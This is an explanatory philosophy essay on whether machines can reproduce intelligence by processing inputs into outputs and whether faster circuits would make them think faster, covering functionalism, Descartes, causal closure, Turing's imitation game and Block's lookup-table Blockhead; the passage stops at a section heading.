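# Can machines reproduce intelligence by processing inputs into outputs, and what does the speed of computers add to the case?

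## What do the two arguments say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines with intelligence, meaning the capacity to solve problems, learn and reach goals across many kinds of task. People who expect this attempt to succeed often give two arguments together. The first is that a brain turns inputs into outputs by physical processing, so a machine that did the same processing would be intelligent too. The second is that electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells (neurons), so a thinking machine would think faster than any human.

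The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris makes both arguments in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He starts by assuming that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, and his evidence is the brain, which consists of atoms and thinks flexibly about many different things. Later he asks his audience to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He argues that because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, this machine would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. (A million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, so his figure is about right.) Although the talk moves smoothly from one argument to the other, they have different premises, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

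### The possibility argument

Written out, the argument about the nature of thinking goes like this:

1. Thinking is the work of a physical system that takes in inputs, processes them and gives outputs.
2. The processing makes the system intelligent. The material does not.
3. A machine can do that processing.

So a machine can be intelligent. Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion, and the disagreements are about the premises.

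Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, give a recent statement of the case in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that brains have parts, that people can in principle understand those parts, and that engineers can in principle build computers that do the same things. A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, objects that defenders of AI describe the senses as "inputs" and behaviour as "outputs" but rarely justify the description by looking at how computers actually work. The objection has some force. On a loose reading of these terms, premise 1 is almost trivially true, since a kettle also takes something in, does something to it and gives something out. That reading gives no reason to think that the processing in a brain resembles the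 processing in a computer, so the reason has to come from premises 2 and 3.

The psychologist Steven Pinker supports premise 2 by explaining mental terms in physical ones. In his account, knowledge is a pattern in matter or energy that is systematically related to states of the world. Reasoning is a physical operation that transforms such patterns while preserving those relations. Purpose is control guided by the difference between the current state and a goal state, roughly as in a thermostat. If this account is right, intelligence needs information, computation and control, none of which depends on a particular material.

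*Will AI Succeed?*, which argues that it will, defends premise 3 by treating it as a question of computability, that is, of whether some step-by-step procedure could produce the result. Mathematicians have proved that certain tasks are not computable, the best-known being to determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). No comparable proof about thinking has won general acceptance, so the paper concludes that there is no logical reason to expect AI to fall short of human intelligence. The lack of a disproof gives the premise some support, but less than a demonstration would, because a procedure might exist that nobody will ever find or that would take far too long to run.

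### Functionalism and the odd–even machine

Premise 2 applies to intelligence the wider view called functionalism, which holds that what makes a mental state the kind it is are its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, not its material. Many ordinary concepts work this way. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, gives the examples of a carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine, and a kidney, which biologists define by its role in filtering blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple definition of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this definition, a creature in a state with those causes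 and effects is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that one kind of mental state can occur in systems made of different materials.

The harder part of the definition is the phrase "other mental states", and Block explains it with a very small machine. The machine receives 1s and 0s one at a time, and after each it reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It has two internal states, S1 and S2. An internal state is a condition that lasts from one input to the next and affects how the machine responds to that next input. The machine starts in S1, and this table describes it completely:

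| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S1 | 0 | "Even" | S1 |
| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |
| S2 | 0 | "Odd" | S2 |

(In a later revision of Block's essay, the printed table has "Odd" and "Even" swapped in the two rows for input 0, which produces wrong answers. The rows above follow a standard parity checker in the University of Washington's *More Moore/Mealy machines*, a set of lecture slides.)

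Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1 and the machine starts in S1. It receives a 1, outputs "Odd" and moves to S2. It then receives a 0, outputs "Odd" again because there has still been only one 1, and stays in S2. Finally, it receives another 1, outputs "Even" and returns to S1. The two 1s produce different outputs because the machine is in a different state when it receives each one. In effect, S1 is the machine's memory that the number of 1s so far is even.

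Block holds that the table fully defines S1. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states that have these relations to each other, to the inputs and to the outputs. An engineer could build the machine from gears and pulleys or from transistors, or could have a few clerks each follow one row of the table. S1 would be the same functional state in each case, though its physical condition would differ. According to functionalism, believing and wanting are states of this kind, defined by vastly larger tables.

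Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, and afterwards labels the water's condition at the first shout "S1", its condition at the second "S2", and the heat exchanged each time "Odd" and "Even". The bucket matches part of the table, but Block denies that it is an odd–even machine, because a real one must also satisfy the rows nobody happened to use. If the input had been a 0, the water would have had to do what the table gives for a 0. Without this requirement, premise 3 would be worthless because it would be true of nearly everything.

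Functionalism also differs from behaviourism, the older view that a mental state is just a disposition to behave in certain ways, because it includes internal states. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. A belief alone doesn't determine behaviour, so a theory of belief has to mention other mental states. Functionalists themselves disagree about how much the inner workings matter. Input–output functionalism considers only how outputs depend on inputs, while Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, argues that a machine could get all its outputs right and still not be intelligent.

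Functionalism is officially neutral about souls. Block notes that an immaterial soul could operate the odd–even machine if it followed the table. Premise 2 therefore does not make premise 1 redundant, because someone could hold that the processing is what counts while denying that anything physical can do it. Functionalism is also broader than computational functionalism, which holds that the roles in question are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI for consciousness, attributes much confusion to writers who treat the two as the same. A machine can fill a role that is not computational. A dialysis machine does the kidney's job in plastic and steel, for example, but a computer model of a kidney filters no blood. If thinking is like arithmetic, a computer that goes through the right steps is thinking. If it is more like filtering blood, running the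 right program would not be enough, although some machine might still think.

### Intelligence and consciousness

None of the three premises mentions experience. A conscious system has experiences, so there is "something it is like" to be that system, a phrase that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Consciousness differs from intelligence. A satellite navigation app finds a route across an unfamiliar city better than most drivers, but hardly anyone thinks the app has experiences. Someone dozing in a warm bath has experiences without solving any problems.

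*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) makes the point with a small program for calculus problems. Such a program could outperform most people at that one task, but no one would be tempted to call it conscious. This narrow example does not settle whether a system could be intelligent across many kinds of task and have no experiences, but the possibility argument does not depend on the answer.

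Distinguishing intelligence from conscious experience changes the force of some well-known objections. Block imagines a vast army of people who together carry out the functional organisation of a human mind and control a robot body. Many readers find it hard to believe that such an army could feel pain or experience red, and this is a serious problem for functionalism about pain. It is much less serious for functionalism about intelligence, because an army that got the robot through a law degree would have solved many problems, whether or not it felt anything.

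Much of the current debate is about experience, and its terms can be misleading. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* uses "computational functionalism" for the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) calls computational functionalism mainstream in philosophy of mind but certainly not the consensus. A reader could reject this view of consciousness and still accept every premise of the possibility argument.

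### The speed argument

The argument about speed also has three premises:

1. Neurons signal slowly.
2. Electronic parts switch far faster.
3. The speed of thought follows the speed of the parts.

People draw two different conclusions from the speed of computers. The first is that if a machine could think, it would think faster than a human. The second, stronger conclusion is that machine intelligence is within reach.

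The comparison between neurons and electronics goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built on it. So have Yudkowsky and Soares, who put the possible advantage at 10,000-fold or more in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. That page argues that computers pull far ahead of people at a kind of calculation soon after people work out how to get computers to do the right calculations at all. Harris also treats speed conditionally, asking his audience to imagine that the machine already exists. He argues separately that someone will build it because people will keep improving their machines. He adds that the rate of progress doesn't matter, and this argument doesn't depend on the million-fold speed of circuits.

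The stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because they cover only how fast the parts work, not what the parts do. An odd–even machine that handled a billion inputs a second would still only count 1s, though faster than any person. The step from speed to intelligence needs an extra premise, such as that a fast enough machine could find the right processing by trying enough candidates. Whether this hypothesis is plausible depends on how many candidates there are.

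### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Even the conditional conclusion depends on premise 3, where "speed" could mean more than one thing. If a bakery takes four hours to turn flour into finished bread, its latency is four hours. If it makes 200 loaves at once, its throughput averages 50 loaves per hour. A second set of ovens and bakers would double the throughput, but a customer who orders a loaf from scratch would still wait four hours, because mixing, rising, shaping and baking each depend on the step before. The number of such steps, here four, is the serial depth, and extra bakers cannot reduce it.

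For a task whose steps all take about the same time, the total time $T$ is the serial depth $d$ multiplied by the latency $\ell$ of one step. Comparing a brain with a machine on the same task then gives

$$\frac{T_{\text{brain}}}{T_{\text{machine}}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{brain}}}{\ell_{\text{machine}}} \times \frac{d_{\text{brain}}}{d_{\text{machine}}}.$$

Premises 1 and 2 of the speed argument concern only the first fraction on the right. If the machine's steps are a million times quicker but it needs a thousand times as many in a row, it thinks a thousand times faster. If it needs a million times as many, it thinks no faster.

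*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of language models, which produce text one token (often part of a word) at a time. A typical model might perform about 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence for each token. If each takes at least 100 microseconds on efficiently used hardware, a token takes at least 20 milliseconds, and the model can produce at most 50 tokens per second in sequence. That is not far from human reading speed, even though the chips' transistors can switch billions of times a second. The figures are rough and apply to one kind of program on one kind of hardware, but they show that switching speed is not a direct measure of the speed of thought.

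The human brain, by contrast, has many slow parts working at once. It has about 100 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion connections, and Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient?* (2018) credits its performance to this massive parallelism. Parallelism raises throughput, but it does not help with every problem. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems, including some in mathematical reasoning and sequential decision-making, are inherently serial because each step depends on the one before and the steps cannot be done efficiently in parallel. If they are right, fast parts should matter most for these problems, provided the machine's design lets it take the steps in sequence. They also argue that current designs, which favour parallel work, face fundamental limits on such problems.

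### Where each premise could fail

Each part of the two arguments faces a different test.

| Part of the argument | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Possibility, premise 1: a physical system does the thinking | Does thinking need a non-physical component? |
| Possibility, premise 2: the processing makes it intelligent, not the material | Is it enough to produce the right outputs for the inputs? Does it matter what the machine is made of? |
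| Possibility, premise 3: a machine can do the processing | Can a computer carry out the processing that a brain does? What have the machines built so far shown? |
| Speed, premises 1 and 2: slow neurons, fast electronics | How fast are neurons and electronic circuits? |
| Speed, premise 3: thought keeps pace with the parts | Would faster switching make a machine think faster? |
| Speed, stronger conclusion: machine intelligence is within reach | Can speed by itself make a system intelligent? |

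## Does thinking need a non-physical component?

Premise 1 of the possibility argument is that a physical system does the thinking. Most Western philosophers from antiquity until well into the modern era would have disagreed, because they were dualists, who took mind and body to be fundamentally different kinds of thing. Before the seventeenth century, they tended to base their case on the intellect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003). If they were right, a machine that copied everything a brain does would still lack the part that thinks.

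### Descartes's two tests

The dualist argument that bears most directly on machines comes from part V of René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637). Descartes imagined a machine that looked and moved like a human being and gave two tests that he thought would always expose it.

The first test is language. Descartes allowed that a machine could utter words, and even words that suit the situation. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place, or cry out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

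The second test is action. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but Descartes expected it to fail at others, and the failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. A machine would therefore need a separate arrangement for every situation, and he thought it "morally impossible" (impossible in practice, though not self-contradictory) for one machine to contain so many. He concluded that the rational soul could not arise from matter and that God must have created it separately. Aristotle had reasoned similarly two thousand years earlier. He argued that the intellect cannot be a material organ because it can take in anything, whereas an organ such as the eye responds to light but not to sound.

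Language models now pass Descartes's first test, which requires a machine to converse as well as the dullest human speaker. They give apt replies on almost any subject, in sentences that nobody wrote for them in advance. The second test is harder because it covers everything a person might have to deal with, and no machine can yet handle a full day of human tasks, such as calming a crying child or clearing a blocked drain. However, Descartes's reason for expecting machines to fail no longer holds. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained that a single digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that moves in steps between distinct states, using a new program for each one but no new parts. Descartes could still object that a machine would need too many programs, but that objection is weaker for machines that learn, because nobody has to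 write their instructions case by case.

This removes one reason for thinking that people have souls, namely that nothing else could explain conversation, but it doesn't show that people lack them. Descartes is usually read as committed to the view that machines cannot imitate some human behaviour, and critics accuse him of badly underestimating machines. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* disputes that reading of his tests. If the paper is right, the criticism doesn't apply to Descartes, though it still applies to the argument that most readers have taken from him.

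### The causal closure argument

The main argument against a non-physical mind starts from the fact that minds move bodies. It has three premises:

1. Closure: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental causation: thoughts cause bodily movements.
3. No double causes: these movements do not routinely have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.

The conclusion is that the thoughts that move our bodies are physical events. Suppose Maria decides to vote for a motion and her arm goes up. By closure, something physical was enough to raise it. Her muscles contracted because motor nerves fired, and the nerves fired because of earlier activity in her brain. By mental causation, her decision raised it too. But her arm did not have two separate causes that were each enough to raise it, as when two assassins shoot a man at the same instant and either bullet is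 enough to kill him. The remaining possibility is that her decision was part of the activity in her brain.

Closure is an empirical claim, and scientists did not always believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) traces the history. Early Newtonian physics set no limit on the kinds of force there could be, and many physicists accepted mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. The conservation of energy, which physicists adopted in the mid-nineteenth century, still allowed mental forces, but only if they obeyed strict laws. Then twentieth-century physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required forces beyond those at work outside living bodies. By the 1950s, only a minority still believed in special mental forces.

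Interactionists, the dualists who think that mind and body affect each other, have a good reply to the argument from energy conservation. Energy stays constant in an isolated system, and interactionists deny that the body is isolated. So the conservation law cannot settle the question by itself, and the case against interactionism depends mainly on evidence from nerve cells. David Papineau thinks that this evidence was already clear by the 1960s, but Alin Cucu argued in 2023 that certain crucial events in neurons still have no sufficient physical explanation. According to the encyclopedia's entry on dualism, Cucu's claim needs further investigation. Some dualists appeal instead to quantum mechanics, which appears to leave some events undetermined. But if earlier physical conditions fix the chances of those events, a mind that changed the chances would still violate closure in its quantum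 form.

Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, gives a subtler reply, which accepts all three premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose that some events in Maria's brain cause a non-physical decision, and that the decision helps to cause further brain events that raise her arm. The first brain events were enough to raise the arm, because they were enough to bring about everything that followed, including the decision. So closure is true. The movement does not have two separate causes either, because the first brain events cause it through the decision. To rule out this possibility, physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, need the stronger principle that the movement has a sufficient physical cause at every moment when it has any cause. Lowe doubts that the evidence supports this principle. Knowing that brain events 100 milliseconds before a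 movement were enough to cause it would not show that purely physical events were still enough at 90 milliseconds.

Lowe is right about the logic, but on this picture some events in Maria's brain would lack a sufficient physical cause in the moment just before them, and researchers studying nerve cells have found little sign of such gaps. In a later version, Lowe made the decision simultaneous with its physical cause, so no experiment could detect the gap. Critics reply that this protects the theory but makes it more complex than one in which the decision does nothing, which would explain the same movements.

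Interactionists accept the premise about mental causation, so their best reply is to use it against closure. They can say that we are surer that pain makes people cry out than that physics is complete, so if pain is not physical, closure must be false. Other dualists, called epiphenomenalists, accept closure and deny that mental events have any physical effects. This is hard to believe, and it also makes it puzzling that conscious states evolved at all, as William James objected in 1890. Still, epiphenomenalism gives no reason to doubt what machines can do, since it holds that the brain already does all the problem-solving without help from non-physical mental events.

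Eugene Mills argues against the third premise, claiming that double causes are less absurd than they sound. A rock breaks a window, the third to break in the house that year. The rock was enough to break the window, but the earlier accidents made it the third. So an event can have a sufficient cause and also a feature that the cause does not explain. But being third depends on how the event compares with others. Maria's decision has to explain why her arm goes up, and activity in her brain already explains that.

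Lowe's reply is therefore the strongest of these, but it only slightly weakens the case for machine intelligence. On his view, every mental event may ultimately have a sufficient physical cause. If the right physical events are enough to produce a non-physical mind, reproducing those events would also produce the mind, and the open question would be which events those are.

### Abilities that depend on brain tissue

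The closure argument doesn't show which part of the brain does what, but doctors have supplied more specific evidence. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man who understood much of what people said to him but could say little except the syllable "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in the man's left frontal lobe. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed tissue from both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison could still converse and reason, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak electric currents to the brains of patients who were awake. In some places the current moved a hand, and in others it stopped the patient from naming a picture.

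The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* lists the argument from this kind of dependence among the scientific objections to dualism. But Penfield himself defended dualism, and the standard reply is that the brain might be only the soul's instrument. A damaged brain could then prevent thought even if the soul were intact, just as a broken piano stops a healthy pianist from playing.

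The comparison suits Broca's patient fairly well, since he seems to have kept much of his understanding and lost the means of expressing it. It suits Molaison less well, because he had lost the ability to form memories, not just to report them. A dualist can answer that the brain stores the soul's memories as a notebook stores a writer's. No brain injury could refute this, because the dualist expects the same losses as the physicalist. But every such answer attributes another ability to the brain rather than the soul. If brain tissue stores the memories and finds the words, a machine that did the same would reproduce a large part of intelligence, whatever else the soul contributes.

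### Turing's answer to the theological objection

Even if the dualist is right that people think with immaterial souls, concluding that machines cannot think requires a further step. Turing considered an objection that takes this step explicitly. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

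Turing rejected every part of this objection but answered it in theological terms. He argued that it implies a serious limit on God's power. An almighty God is free to give a soul to an elephant, though we might expect Him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough for a soul to use. The same applies to a machine. People find the idea harder to accept for a machine, but in Turing's view this only means that they think God less likely to consider the circumstances suitable. Nor would people who build such machines be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents do when they have children, since both would be providing a home for a soul that God had made.

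Turing called this "mere speculation" and said that theological arguments did not much impress him. It is still a good reply to the objection, because it shows that "thinking needs a soul" and "no machine can think" are separate claims. The second needs its own support, such as a revelation that God gives souls only to humans. However, the reply gives no reason to expect that God would give a soul to a machine.

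### Dualists who accept machine minds, and physicalists who don't

Few dualists today argue from language or reasoning. The most influential modern arguments concern conscious experience, and many of their defenders are property dualists. A property dualist holds that experience involves properties over and above everything in physics, but does not claim that there is a separate immaterial thing that has them. (A substance dualist, such as Descartes, does claim this.)

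The Australian philosopher David Chalmers made the best-known case with the idea of a zombie, an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person with no experiences at all. It goes as follows:

1. We can conceive of a zombie without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of one, a zombie is possible.
3. So a zombie is possible, and consciousness must be something over and above the physical.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Critics point out that people can seemingly conceive of water that is not H₂O, even though such water is impossible if the philosopher Saul Kripke is right. Chalmers answers that we can be wrong about what water is because the word "water" refers to whatever underlies the clear liquid in lakes and rivers, whereas "pain" refers to the feeling itself, with nothing underneath to be wrong about. His critics can still deny that what we can conceive is any guide to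 what is possible.

A zombie's behaviour is what matters for the possibility argument. A zombie has the same brain as its conscious twin, so it passes the same exams and repairs the same engines. By the definition of intelligence used here, it is just as intelligent. Anyone who makes the zombie argument has therefore already granted that physical processing is enough for intelligence, and is asking only what else is needed for experience.

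A person can believe in both machine minds and a non-physical component. Chalmers thinks that experience is not physical, but also that a machine with the right organisation would have it. He supports this with a thought experiment in which electronic parts replace a person's neurons one at a time. On his view, laws of nature connect experience to a system's organisation, and those laws apply to silicon as much as to cells. He has since said that he prefers substance dualism to property dualism.

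Denying that thinking needs a non-physical component does not settle whether a computer could think. The American philosopher John Searle rejected souls and held that brains produce minds by biological processes, somewhat as stomachs digest food. He accepted that some machine might think, since he regarded the brain as a kind of machine, but his Chinese room argument concludes that running a program could never be enough. The physicist Roger Penrose also thinks that thought has a physical explanation, but one that involves physics no computer could calculate. Both men accept premise 1 of the possibility argument but disagree with a later step.

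### What philosophers believe

The best figures on philosophers' opinions come from Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In October and November 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. The percentages who accept an answer include those who only "lean toward" it.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
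| "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)": current AI systems | Accept 3.4%, reject 82.4% |
| The same question: future AI systems | Accept 39.2%, reject 26.8% |

The answers about AI are from two years before ChatGPT, and opinion on current systems may well have changed since. These answers also concern consciousness, and none of the survey's 100 questions was about whether a machine could be intelligent.

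The totals nevertheless confirm that the two issues come apart. More philosophers rejected physicalism (32.1%) than ruled out conscious AI in the future (26.8%), so at least some non-physicalists must have left the possibility open. In the other direction, 67.1% said that there is no understanding in Searle's Chinese room. Together with the 51.9% who favoured physicalism this comes to well over 100%, so some philosophers must hold both views. (About 1,700 people answered the question about physicalism and only about 1,000 to 1,100 answered each of the other two, so both inferences assume that the smaller groups had roughly the same opinions as the larger one.)

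## Is it enough to produce the right outputs for the inputs?

According to premise 2 of the possibility argument, processing, not material, makes a system intelligent. The premise leaves open how much of the processing matters. A machine might give the same outputs as a person for every input but produce them in a completely different way. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine would be intelligent or only seem so.

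### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about outputs. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human.

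Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, but the interrogator can still ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imagined witness takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and is off by 100, presumably because imitating a person includes imitating human mistakes.

Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the imitation game. Failure therefore proves little, and the dispute is about what passing would prove. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

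### Block's lookup table

The best-known objection to judging intelligence by outputs alone comes from Block's 1981 paper. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers take every conversation that two people could type in an hour and store only those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

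To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them as one particular person would. In a later essay, Block suggests his Aunt Bubbles, whose nephew has brought her in to answer silly questions. If the interrogator asks her to explain general relativity, she might reply that he should ask her nephew, since he is the professor. If the interrogator then types gibberish, the table also contains a reply in which she says her nephew warned her about weird messages.

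Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

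On Block's view, a machine can be intelligent without thinking as we do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles just as humans do but whose minds work very differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He objects only to certain ways of producing the behaviour. His objection doesn't depend on the programmers, because a table that arose by cosmic accident would be equally stupid. He thinks the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits he can't say much more about what richness is, and anyone who doesn't share his reaction to the table will find this a gap in the argument.

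Some critics look for the fault in the machine's behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One weakness is that a table written last year cannot produce sensible replies about this morning's news. Block answers that a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years could still be intelligent, and the programmers could choose to imitate one. The table also has no replies for anything said after the hour is over, but the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, including one longer than a human life.

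### How big the table would be

A small example shows the scale of the programmers' task. Suppose that a conversation has 200 words in all, which would take less than two minutes to say aloud, and that each word can be any of 1,000. The number of possible conversations is

$$1{,}000^{200} = (10^{3})^{200} = 10^{600}.$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each entry in the table took one atom, there would be too few atoms by the 27th word. Even if the table left out nonsense, and only ten of the 1,000 words could sensibly come next at each place, there would still be $10^{200}$ conversations. Block estimates about $10^{1500}$ for an hour's test, assuming 100 sentences of 20 words each and $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences to choose from.

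### Books that add and books that don't

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque uses the size of such tables to defend Turing. He imagines someone in a room who cannot add. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to use a book to pass back the totals.

Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and so on until they reach a total, which they copy out. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding. But Book A would need $10^{200}$ entries, so it cannot exist.

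Book B is only a pamphlet. It contains a grid with the sums of all pairs of single digits, and short instructions for using the grid over and over. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8 in the grid, finds 15, and keeps the 5 as the last digit. Next they look up the 1 from 15 with the 5 from 158, find 06, and keep the 6. Finally they look up the 1 from 158 with the 0 from 06 and find 01. The kept digits make 165. By repeating this procedure down each column of numbers, the person gets the correct total for any list.

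Levesque claims that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even without realising that the symbols are numbers. This is convincing, since children learn to add by much the same method. Book B also contains a lookup table, though with only 100 entries. So a system that looks things up can still be doing arithmetic, provided it has a general method for combining what it looks up.

The odd–even machine illustrates the same point. A table with a separate entry for every string of 200 ones and zeros would need $2^{200}$ entries, or about $10^{60}$. The machine does the job with four rows, because it tracks only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and nothing else about the past affects its output.

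Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, proposed defining an intelligent system as one that replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Scott Aaronson (2011) likewise argued, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that philosophers should take seriously the difference between a feasible program and an impossibly large lookup table.

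Block has two answers. The first is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, no possible universe contains a married bachelor, whatever its laws of physics. In the same way, if intelligence is the ability to give sensible replies, no possible universe contains an unintelligent machine with that ability. But a universe where matter is infinitely divisible might have room for the table, so the definition fails.

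Block also answers that a rule about storage is a rule about the inside of the machine. Daniel Dennett suggested a similar amendment to him in 1978, and Block replied that anyone who accepts it has conceded that outputs are not enough.

Block is right about the definition, but Levesque and Shieber have the better case about what a real machine's performance is evidence for. Nobody will ever meet a machine that gets through a long, unrestricted conversation using a complete table, so a machine that gets through one must work in some other way. Levesque acknowledges that the other way might still be devious, and the size a complete table would need doesn't rule that out.

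In an example that needs no giant table, Block imagines a computer that tracks every particle in your body and works out what your fingers would type. It could go on for a decade with the same equipment, but he thinks it would be computing the paths of particles rather than doing philosophy. He has similar doubts about a computer that simulates your neurons, though he says he lacks the space to argue for them properly. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and that the unintelligent ones are those whose states do not affect one another as our mental states do. The states in a faithful simulation of every neuron might well affect one another in that way, so the neuron simulation is the least persuasive of his examples.

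### Pelczar's defence of outputs

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar accepts that a machine with the right inputs and outputs would have beliefs, desires and intelligence even if it worked entirely by lookup, a conclusion Block finds absurd. He places his view, input–output functionalism, on a spectrum with three others.

| View | What a mind like ours requires | Whom Pelczar associates with it |
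|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right dispositions to behave, whatever mechanism sustains them | Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient |
| Input–output functionalism | A natural or artificial brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way | David Lewis and David Armstrong |
| Mainstream functionalism | The right organisation between input and output as well | Most current philosophers of mind |
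| Organicism | A biological organism | Block |

He puts Block at the far end because Block recently stressed that the only systems we are sure are sentient use electrochemical signals. That doesn't commit Block to the same view of intelligence, and his Martian example suggests that he was more liberal about intelligence in 1981.

Pelczar extends Block's machine from conversation to everything a person does. In this version, surgeons remove your brain, and a computer running a vast Excel workbook controls your body by radio. The computer finds the current state of your senses in the first column of a sheet, sends your muscles the command in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The workbook needs many sheets because a single sheet would always give the same output for the same input, so your body could never learn anything. (The odd–even machine would need only two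 sheets.) Pelczar stipulates that your body then behaves exactly as it would if your brain still controlled it. Philosophers call this creature Blockhead.

Pelczar's causal argument has two premises:

1. Our beliefs, desires and other cognitive features are what is primarily responsible for the behaviour and dispositions that we normally take as signs of them.
2. The features primarily responsible for that behaviour and those dispositions are input–output features of our brains.

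So our cognitive features are input–output features. By "primarily responsible" he means that a feature is typically the immediate cause of the behaviour, or directly sustains the disposition. The dispositions matter more than the behaviour. An atheist who plays a believer on stage says what a believer would say, but he is disposed to deny that God exists once the play is over.

A mainstream functionalist has reason to dispute premise 2, which Pelczar calls uncontroversial. As Block notes, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that brittleness does not cause a glass to break, since calling the glass brittle only means that it breaks easily. The cause is the knock together with the structure of the glass. An input–output disposition looks rather like brittleness, because it summarises what a brain would do, while the wiring explains why. Pelczar can answer that his input–output features also include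 the actual firing of motor neurons, which does make muscles move. But someone can believe for forty years that voles are mammals, and for nearly all that time the belief causes no motor neuron to fire.

Pelczar's evolutionary argument starts from the claim that brains evolved to think, much as lungs evolved to breathe. Genes that build brains spread because those brains make bodies behave in useful ways. The wiring affects behaviour only through the brain's inputs and outputs, so natural selection favours brains mainly for their input–output properties. It also favours them mainly for cognitive traits such as memory and planning. Pelczar infers that the cognitive traits are the input–output properties.

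This may explain why brains exist without explaining what thinking is. A medical school might select students entirely by their exam answers, but it would not follow that knowing medicine consists in giving those answers, since most of the students can give them because they know medicine. Pelczar admits that a mainstream functionalist could similarly say that cognition has as much to do with how brains guide behaviour as with the fact that they do. He therefore rests his case on a challenge to name something in the brain's wiring that cognition requires and to explain why it is necessary.

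### What Blockhead might lack

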